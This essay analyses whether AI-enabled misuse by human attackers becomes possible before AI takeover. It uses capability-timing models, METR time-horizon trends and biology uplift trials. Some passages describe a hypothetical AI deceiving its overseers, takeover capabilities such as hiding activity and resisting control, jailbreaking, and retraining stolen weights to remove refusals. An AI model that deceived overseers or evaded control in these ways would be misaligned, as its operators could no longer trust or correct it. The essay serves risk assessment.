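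People supplied almost everything else, but Stuxnet's code did some of the concealment itself. It fed false information to the technicians at Natanz, the Iranian site, where its operators could not step in. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* recalls this in a scenario where a future AI deceives its human overseers the same way. Stuxnet's makers could write the deception in advance because they knew so much about the plant. An attacker who knows less about the target needs software that can work out what to do when it gets there, so what a human can supply in advance depends on how predictable the attack will be.

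Stuxnet also belongs in the right-hand column of the table. It shows that a weapon without agency can do serious damage when a state directs it, but it is little evidence of what a lone attacker could do.

### Has the agency only moved?

Someone who accepts Carlsmith's account could say that the altered story changes nothing, because the man and his machine together have all three properties and so form the kind of system Carlsmith warned about.

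An attack requires the same functions when a human takes over some of them from the AI, and the substitution argument depends on this. But who performs them matters, for three reasons. Police, courts and access controls can act on people, while dealing with a machine's goals requires technical work on the machine. People working with AI systems leave traces, such as messages and purchases, that a single system's internal computation doesn't. And there is a limit to how much a human can supervise.

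The point about prevention seems right, since police can arrest a human attacker but not a set of model weights. The point about traces is weakest for lone attackers, where it would help most. An agency running a large operation leaves a long trail, while a loner using a chatbot leaves a chat log. If a company runs the model, it can read that log, but if he runs a model on his own computer, nobody else will see it.

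### Is this ordinary dual-use technology?

One could say the substitution argument only repeats that powerful tools are dangerous in the wrong hands, since nuclear physics, microbiology and software can all be used for good or bad ends. *The AI Risk Spectrum* comes close to this when it calls technology "an amplifier of intentions". It traces how many people one person could harm, from about 5 with a rock to 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945.

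That comparison leaves out the work needed to produce the weapon. Nobody in 1945 could have built a nuclear bomb alone, because it took a government, an industry and a huge workforce. Weapons had become far more destructive, but they also took far more people to make. AI would break that pattern if it reduced the number of people needed.

People usually answer the objection by pointing to three differences. One AI system could help with biology, hacking and propaganda. Copying it costs almost nothing, unlike copying a laboratory. AI also keeps improving, so rules written for one model soon go out of date.

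The strongest of these arguments is that AI can be copied. *AI and Cheap Weapons* uses the term "Proliferation by Default" for what happens as the price of AI systems with weapons-relevant skills falls. But users can copy a model only if they have its weights, and copying it doesn't give them the materials for a weapon. Breadth matters because, although each attacker needs only one route, a broad system can fill a different gap for each of thousands of attackers. The argument that AI keeps improving is the weakest, since most technologies improve.

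The objection is largely right about what kind of problem this is, but the substitution argument survives because none of the four steps requires the danger to be new. The dual-use comparison also suggests a remedy. Controls on nuclear material restrict something that knowledge can't replace. Karnofsky, who writes that "No AI risk is only about AI," makes the same point about biology, where restricting key materials and technologies might reduce the risk whatever the AI can explain.

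### Would solving alignment take care of misuse?

If researchers learned to align a fully autonomous system, the same methods might also make a simple chatbot safe. The reply in defense of the argument is mainly that misuse requires less of the AI, so it could happen before researchers solve the alignment problem. This reply assumes the ordering in dispute, and it wouldn't help if alignment came first.

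A better reply is that following instructions correctly can't prevent harm when the instruction is harmful, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. One could aim instead for a system that refuses harmful instructions. Shevlane and colleagues count resistance to malicious users among the things an alignment test should look for, so the objection is partly right.

However, a model's refusals have to work against people who try to defeat them. Users can trick a model into breaking its rules, a problem that Karnofsky describes as open, and a thief with the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses. Anthropic's policy therefore treats theft and modification of weights separately from dangerous goals. Even a perfect alignment method would protect only the copies its developer controls.

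### One person can direct only so many systems

Defenders of the argument concede that human attention is limited. Suppose an attacker directs AI agents that each need three minutes of his judgment every hour. He can run 20 of them if he does nothing else. With 2,000 agents, giving each one three minutes would take him 100 hours, so each would have to work without him for more than four days at a time.

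A human attacker can direct more agents only by letting them decide more for themselves, which means the AI must again be able to plan and handle obstacles. He could hire human supervisors instead, but then he would have to hide an organization. The advantage of misuse therefore shrinks as an attack requires more simultaneous decisions.

Attackers may accept that trade. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, an analyst named Ball expects malicious actors to deploy swarms of agents deliberately, with advantages that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in lacked. The limit also hardly matters when the harm, like a pathogen, can spread after its release without anyone directing it.

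### What neither of them can supply

A human attacker can make up for what the AI lacks only if, between them, they can do everything the attack requires. If neither can perform a necessary task, the attack can't succeed, however well the AI performs the others.

Suppose a novice has a 2 percent chance of getting the knowledge right and a 50 percent chance of managing everything else, so he succeeds 1 percent of the time. An AI that raises the first chance to 80 percent raises his overall chance to 40 percent. If his chance of managing everything else is only 5 percent, because he can't get the materials or has clumsy hands, the same AI raises his overall chance from 0.1 percent to 4 percent. The AI multiplies his chance by forty in both cases, but in the second even perfect advice couldn't raise it above 5 percent.

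Kempkey and colleagues reach a similar judgment about terrorism. They multiply the rate of attempts by the rate of success and by severity, and think AI-assisted planning will probably raise both rates. They are less sure about severity, because an attacker still faces physical barriers that planning doesn't remove. They rate only the direction of each change, and they assume that the attackers get access to capable models.

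This helps explain why some kinds of misuse cause more worry than others. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* singles out cyberattacks and bioweapons as near-term dangers, partly because the capabilities involved are "software-focused". That description fits hacking much better than biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work.

An AI that can't do a physical task might hire people to do it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents could soon plan crimes and recruit humans with the skills the agents lack, telling each recruit only what they need to know. The AI would have to find suitable people, persuade them and keep them from comparing notes. A novice who relies on an AI for this needs a far more capable system than one who only needs a science tutor.

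A human attacker may not supply the intent to cause an existential catastrophe. Torres (2016) argues that most terrorists would be unlikely to cause one on purpose, since nationalists, separatists and others with political aims need the world to survive. Very few people want to kill everyone, though many may want to kill hundreds. An obedient AI can't supply the missing intent, and if it formed that intent itself, the case would no longer be misuse.

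## Does needing fewer capabilities mean the danger comes sooner?

AI needs fewer capabilities to help a human attacker than to take over on its own, because the attacker supplies the intent, money and physical labor. Needing fewer capabilities doesn't by itself mean that the attack will become possible first. It could become possible later than a takeover if it depends on a capability that AI develops late and that a takeover doesn't require.

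### When a shorter list guarantees an earlier date

A type of catastrophe becomes possible when AI systems gain the last capability it requires. Suppose takeover requires hacking, deception and long-range planning, and AI systems become good enough at these in years 2, 4 and 7 from now. Takeover becomes possible in year 7, but if an attacker needs only the hacking, misuse becomes possible in year 2. Whatever the dates, takeover can't become possible before misuse, because it requires hacking too.

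Now suppose the attacker needs virology instead, and AI systems become good enough at it in year 9. He still needs only one capability and takeover needs three, but takeover becomes possible two years before his attack does.

Misuse is certain to become possible no later than takeover only if takeover requires every capability that the attacker's AI must have, at the same level or higher. If takeover doesn't require one of those capabilities, or requires it only at a lower level, takeover could become possible first. Where each outcome has several routes, every takeover route must require all the capabilities of at least one misuse route. Even then, both could become possible on the same day, as would happen if hacking were the last of the three capabilities to arrive.

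Hacking comes closest to meeting this condition. A system that has to break into computers and stop their owners from retaking them would need to hack at least as well as one that assists a criminal. But people might give the system access, and it could then need less hacking skill than the criminal does.

Biology fits the condition less well. None of the ten functions of a takeover requires expertise in viruses or the ability to coach a beginner through an experiment, since an AI could gain power through money, hacking and persuasion instead. A state weapons program needs research as good as that of the world's best teams, so it may also require more advanced biology than any takeover would.

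A system capable of takeover would probably have textbook knowledge of virology, having learned it from the same mass of text as everything else. But developers could prevent this by leaving virology out of the training data. The order of the two dangers would then depend on choices made in training and wouldn't follow from logic alone.

### Adding up the arrival dates

When neither danger's list of required capabilities contains the other's, which danger comes first is a matter of probability. Nobody has measured how likely these capabilities are to arrive by a given date, so the numbers below are illustrative.

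Suppose six capabilities will each arrive within the next ten years, independently and with every moment equally likely. By year 5, a misuse route that needs one particular capability has a 50 percent chance of being open, while a takeover route that needs all six has a chance of 0.5^6, or about 1.6 percent. By year 9 the chances are 90 percent and 53 percent, so the relative advantage of needing fewer capabilities shrinks over time.

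The average date also gets later as more capabilities are needed. The last of n such capabilities arrives on average in year 10n/(n + 1), which is year 5 for one capability and about year 8.6 for six.

Having alternative routes speeds up misuse more than takeover. If any one of three capabilities would be enough for some attacker, the first of them arrives on average in year 2.5. A takeover might have alternative routes too, but three routes that each need six capabilities, with none shared, bring the average date forward only from year 8.6 to year 7.5.

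If the one capability that misuse needs isn't among the six that takeover needs, there are seven capabilities, each equally likely to arrive last. Takeover becomes possible before misuse only if the misuse capability arrives last, which happens one time in seven. If the misuse capability is one of the six, takeover never becomes possible before misuse.

All of this assumes that every capability is equally hard to develop. Suppose a state wants a weapon that no team has ever designed, and the one AI capability it needs arrives in year 9. Suppose also that a takeover needs six skills at roughly the level of a competent programmer or office manager, and that these arrive between years 2 and 5 because companies are training AI systems for such work. Takeover then becomes possible four years before the misuse. The example is somewhat contrived, since an AI system would probably need more than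 office skills to defeat everyone trying to regain control, but it is less so if companies have already given AI systems control.

There is also a delay between when a catastrophe becomes possible and when it happens. Suppose misuse becomes possible in year 5, but so few people want mass death that the chance of a successful attack is only 2 percent a year. The chance of an attack before takeover becomes possible in year 8.6 is then about 7 percent. If the first systems capable of takeover were likely to try it and succeed within a year or two, takeover would probably happen first, even though misuse became possible first.

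### Do the capabilities arrive together?

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that the capabilities arrive independently. If all six came from a single advance, they would arrive together, and the chance of having all six by year 5 would be 50 percent, the same as for a single capability.

The gap between the chance of having one capability and the chance of having all six is much smaller if the capabilities tend to arrive together. Suppose the first has a 50 percent chance of arriving by some date, and each further one has a 90 percent chance given that the earlier ones have arrived. The chance of having all six is then 0.5 × 0.9^5, or about 30 percent, compared with about 1.6 percent if each had an independent 50 percent chance.

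There is good evidence that AI abilities rise together. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*. A model's 50 percent time horizon, as defined in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, but METR found similar exponential trends in other fields.

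The writer Ramez Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, as a rule of thumb, a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, has come with one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. If a general score tracks a specific skill that closely, the two probably have common causes.

But abilities that improve at the same rate can reach a threshold years apart. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon is 100 times longer in one field than in another, the weaker field is almost seven doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, the weaker field would take more than two years to catch up to the stronger field's current level.

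AI abilities vary even within a single line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on their own at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Abilities also vary across fields. AI systems can answer science questions at an expert level, but Bengio and colleagues found that they recover poorly from errors on long tasks, which a takeover would almost certainly involve.

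METR's newest tests suggest that AI models' judgment lags behind their coding. METR updated its measurements in a November 2026 post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the same gap but says that some abilities are still improving exponentially. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

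A likely reason is that developers have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder where success is vague or slow to confirm. Hacking is easy to check because the intruder either gets in or doesn't. There is almost no feedback on judgments such as whether a government would notice a slow grab for power, or whether to wait another year. A human attacker can make these judgments, though perhaps badly, while an AI acting alone has to make them all. This is the best evidence for expecting a gap, but it comes from research tasks, and nobody has tested the judgments a takeover would require.

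### How long would a gap last?

Suppose that helping an attacker requires AI systems to do tasks that take an expert 2.5 hours, and that takeover requires them to do tasks that take an expert a 40-hour week. The takeover tasks are 16 times as long, which is four doublings. The gap lasts for the number of doublings (the base-2 logarithm of the ratio) multiplied by the doubling time. If the length of tasks AI systems can do doubles every 7 months, the gap lasts 28 months. If it doubles every 4 months, the gap lasts 16 months.

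These two lengths are assumptions too. A takeover might instead require a working year, or about 2,000 hours, while misuse requires one hour. The gap would then be eleven doublings, which would take about three and a half to six and a half years.

The doubling time depends on which models and tasks one counts. In January, METR (2026) calculated that the 50 percent time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. METR had just changed its tasks, and the old set gave 165.3 days since 2023. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR updated in November. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written soon after the January figures, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, but argues that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing spending.

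Progress may instead be getting faster. After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's models had been improving on a general capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the gains. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

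| Assumed pace | Doubling time | A sixteenfold gap lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole series since 2019 (METR) | 196.5 days | 26 months |
| Since 2023, old task set (METR) | 165.3 days | 22 months |
| Since 2023, new task set (METR) | 130.8 days | 17 months |
| Tenfold a year (*METR Time Horizons*) | 3.6 months | 14 months |
| New task set, sped up 1.9 times | 69 days | 9 months |

The bottom row is the most speculative. It assumes that growth in time horizons speeds up in step with Anthropic's index and that other companies keep pace. With METR's wider range for the speed-up, its estimate becomes 6 to 13 months.

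The trend has held up well to reanalysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human experts took, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift the dates of misuse and takeover without changing the gap between them. But the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

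It is much harder to say where the newest models stand. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, so the uncertainty about one model is nearly as wide as the whole sixteenfold gap. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this uncertainty to the small number of very long tasks, many of which have only guessed human completion times. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artifact. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable when made with the set of tasks it used before November.

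The progress needed to close a sixteenfold gap also depends on where the gap falls on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A gap between 2 and 32 minutes might close in one or two model releases, while a gap between 2.5 and 40 hours would probably last much longer.

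Real work is harder still. Naam compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time with company data, and finds the estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. OpenAI's own figures suggest somewhat faster progress. Its agents' estimated success rate was 23 percent on research tasks of two to four hours in March, and 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours by October, so task length at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months.

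Takeover would require messy real-world work from start to finish, whereas an attacker can break his problem into well-defined questions for a chatbot. If the benchmarks overstate AI's ability most on messy work, the time between AI enabling misuse and being capable of takeover is longer than the table suggests. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly plateau, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. A plateau after AI becomes useful to attackers could leave misuse possible but takeover out of reach for many years, while an acceleration could shorten the gap to months.

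### What the evidence has to show

The danger from misuse will come before the danger from takeover only if AI help actually brings attackers within reach of a catastrophe. The best evidence of this would come from uplift trials that compare how well people do with and without AI on tasks close to those attackers would face.

For misuse to become dangerous first, the capability that attackers need must also arrive before the slowest capability on the takeover list. Progress on five of the seven takeover capabilities would be weak evidence about when takeover could happen if the other two are far behind. Researchers would have to identify the slowest capabilities, which currently seem to include judgment and recovery from errors over long periods, and measure how far they are from the required level. If models in a test ran a difficult project for months, made sound decisions without clear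 feedback and hid what they were doing, that would be strong evidence against misuse coming first, even if the same models were poor at virology.

Misuse comes first only if the gap is also longer than the time attackers need to get hold of the AI and use it. METR credited much of the recent acceleration to unreleased Anthropic models, which the public couldn't use, but a power-seeking system could start acting inside the company. If attackers get a capability six months after it first exists and then need a year of laboratory work, the gap has to be longer than 18 months. At the paces in the table, a sixteenfold gap would be long enough in two of the five rows.

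## How much does AI help novices with dangerous biology?

A chatbot's knowledge matters to a novice only if it gets him further than the internet would. AI systems already outscore most specialists on tests. In early 2025, one of OpenAI's models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own fields, according to a February 2026 post for METR by a co-author of the main laboratory trial on this question. But a high test score doesn't show that a beginner using the same model can make an experiment work.

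### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological sciences. Everyone got four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. They switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

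Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a low-risk one that can't replicate on its own. The researchers told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

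The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 AI users did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 people who had only the internet (6.6 percent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
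|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

AI users did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant in the full group. The difference in growing cells came closest. AI users succeeded at this task about six days earlier and in fewer attempts, and their advantage was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80 percent against 63 percent).

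AI users also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at each step except the last one in DNA assembly. They estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance.

They then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely result is therefore a modest gain, but AI might also reduce the chance by about a quarter or multiply it by more than two and a half. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

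### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main comparison provides little evidence about moderate effects. If two more AI users had finished, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8 percent to 6.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI either seriously hindering novices or substantially helping them.

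Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the completion rate they saw, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36 percent of the time, and a tripling about 73 percent. So the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a doubling.

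Active Site explains the low completion rate by noting that the chance of finishing all three core tasks is the product of the chances of finishing each. This is only roughly right. Multiplying the rates in the table gives 2.0 percent for the AI group and 1.2 percent for the internet group, well below the actual completion rates, because the same few people tended to succeed at several tasks. An average therefore hides a small number of novices who are much more capable than the rest and who matter most for misuse.

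For the three core tasks together, the statistical model estimated a 1.32-fold gain, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the internet group's 6.6 percent success rate, AI users would succeed almost 9 percent of the time at the central estimate and about 16 percent at the top of the interval. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many people would try and how much harder a real attack is than these tasks.

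The trial was easier than an attack in some ways. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, they did the steps as separate tasks, and some of the tasks were simplified. But they had only 156 hours and could not study outside the sessions, while a determined attacker could take years.

Some participants may also have used the AI badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photo of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to show an adviser. But people who used the AI more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so the problem was probably not just a lack of effort. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the AI was helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

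The trial's most obvious limitation is that participants used the models available in mid-2025, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The METR post says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. It proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. It also says the results led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, and that the trial settled a major disagreement about how well novices do without AI.

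### Wrong advice

DNA assembly was the only task on which AI users did worse, and few people in either group managed it. One explanation is that the work takes manual skill, which a chatbot can't provide. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested this by reading participants' lab notebooks and their conversations with the AI. Their reanalysis for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, appeared in November 2026.

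Before any laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them, which required only analysis at a computer. The original study recorded 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the hands-on work looked like the obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 AI users had used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four others had the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41 percent, not the 21 percent implied by the original count.

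If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 AI users (32 percent) would have assembled the DNA, twice the actual share. This estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right pieces were probably also more careful in the lab.

The finding also doesn't show that AI users got worse guidance than they would have found on their own. These counts cover only the AI group, and the internet group made mistakes too. Hong and colleagues found that AI users put in their first requests sooner but were about as likely as the internet group to request the correct materials. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

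Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly written questions much better. The mid-2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with today's models, and a new trial might well find more uplift. However, they tested the newer models' advice without having people follow it. Even with the right pieces and method, 17 of the 29 participants failed. SecureBio scientists, including Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on lab inexperience to stop attackers, and the 41 percent success rate gives them some support.

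### Tests at a computer

Studies without laboratory work have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems related to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did long coding tasks with or without AI.

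Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts using only the internet had scores on four of the eight sets, and novices with AI beat them on three of those four. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

The multiplier sounds more dramatic than the scores behind it, because novices with AI still got most answers wrong. According to the commentary *Novice Uplift?*, their accuracy was 17 percent, compared with 5 percent without AI. The ratio of those scores is only 3.4, so the published multiplier presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between questions or people.

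The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had what Zhang and colleagues describe as ample time. Participants also knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the questions online. None of this seems enough to explain a fourfold difference, but the study measured how well people answered hard questions, and the novices' scores started close to zero.

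The AI models often did better alone than when helping novices. Hindustan Times reported that on a virology troubleshooting test, experts scored 22 percent, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent. The newest of those models may be better than the ones the novices used, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern among the models in their own study. Novices asked poor questions or failed to recognize good answers.

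### What developers have found

AI companies run their own trials, mostly on written plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric. Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, which contributed to its decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. With groups this small, one or two very good planners could change the average a lot. The institute found no comparable trial from the six other companies it examined.

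Anthropic has continued this work with stronger models. The web summary *RSP Evaluations* covers the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In a virology trial, people using that model made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.5. People did better with the older Opus model than with the newer one, which suggests that the trial is too noisy for small differences to mean much, although the drop to 4.3 is larger. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial based on a catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the AI and likely to succeed.

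The cards from June 2026 are less specific. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up the work of people who already have expertise. Anthropic offers its more powerful Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. The public version, Fable 5, has the same weights with added safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity.

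Amazon researchers and outside specialists got a more mixed result in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They asked people with little relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Participants in the biology trial had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a biology degree. Some people planned without AI on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Others planned only once, either with AI or without it. This let the researchers measure separately whether AI helps people write a plan and whether it helps them improve one they already have.

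Specialists scored each plan's accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of success without knowing which group it came from. They rated some plans written with AI as equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a meaningful gain over using the internet only for radiological attacks. So in biology, a model can give instructions that specialists rate highly without improving on what a novice could have found elsewhere.

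Older models gave even less help. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND experiment with 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023 that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant gain from GPT-4. The largest recorded gains come from written tests, although not all written tests have shown uplift.

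### Why plans improve more than experiments

Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's benefits so far are mostly in digital tasks, and warn against directly comparing estimates from different kinds of study. The estimates differ partly because each study measured something different. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 is for correct answers, Anthropic's 2.53 is for marks on a rubric, and Hong and colleagues' 1.42 is for work with cells and DNA.

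A plan with one fatal mistake can still get a high mark from a grader, but the experiment will fail. Suppose critical failures occur at random, so that the number in each protocol follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is 6.6, about 0.14 percent of protocols will have none. If it is 4.3, about 1.4 percent will have none, which is ten times as many, but almost everyone still fails. Rubric scores would easily show the drop in critical failures, while a laboratory trial with 77 people in each group would on average produce about one success with the better model and almost none with the other, too few to tell the models apart.

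Written tests are also short. Anthropic's planners had at most two days, whereas the laboratory participants had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and could tell from a failed attempt that something was wrong. Those without AI had time to watch videos, read and try again. AI users grew their cells six days sooner, an advantage that might have looked like a difference in ability on a two-day test.

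In a written test, the AI can also do the whole task. A novice who copies a good answer gets the same mark as one who understands it, and many participants in Zhang and colleagues' study would have scored higher by copying the AI's answers. In the laboratory, someone has to carry out the steps and notice when the cells look unhealthy. YouTube's popularity suggests that some of these skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

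The ratio in the laboratory was probably well below two, which suggests that AI users' plans were often not much better in practice than what the others had found online. The reanalysis of the notebooks also supports this. The other obstacles a novice faces don't explain the small ratio, because they lower his chance of success by the same proportion with or without AI.

A large uplift in laboratory skill might not increase the danger by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway, and says the risk of the whole pathway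 is very hard to test.

### Is knowledge one capability?

The argument that misuse needs fewer capabilities often treats expert knowledge as a single thing that the AI adds. The trials suggest that for a novice it is at least four:

- *Recalling* facts and standard methods.
- *Adapting* them to the materials and problem at hand.
- *Spotting errors* in a plan, including the AI's own.
- *Being usable* by someone who can't judge the answer.

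AI systems are strongest at recall. In the laboratory trial, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a routine procedure that many sources describe. They had much more trouble with DNA assembly, where the AI had to analyze their particular sequences and often made mistakes.

Newer tests show a similar weakness in adapting methods. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests reasoning about real laboratory procedures, found that models are fairly good at working out which conclusions experimental evidence supports. They do worse when a task depends on an expert's sense of the best approach, which may explain their lower scores on troubleshooting and on adapting a procedure to new circumstances.

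*BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) asked models to design complete DNA-assembly experiments. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27 percent of the tasks that required a full protocol. The models failed mostly because they omitted checks that an experienced molecular biologist makes routinely, and rarely because they lacked basic knowledge.

GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once when given ten attempts at each. This helps only someone who can tell which attempt is right. An experienced biologist might read ten protocols and discard the bad ones, while a novice might have to try them all and lose time and materials on each failure.

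Spotting errors matters more as the work gets longer. If a procedure involves 20 decisions and an AI gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it will get all 20 right only about 12 percent of the time. If it can also catch and correct two thirds of its mistakes, this rises to about 51 percent, without any new knowledge of biology. *LABBench2* (2026) tests error detection separately from design. In one set of tasks, a model must find a single error that experts planted in a working protocol, and in another it must produce a complete design.

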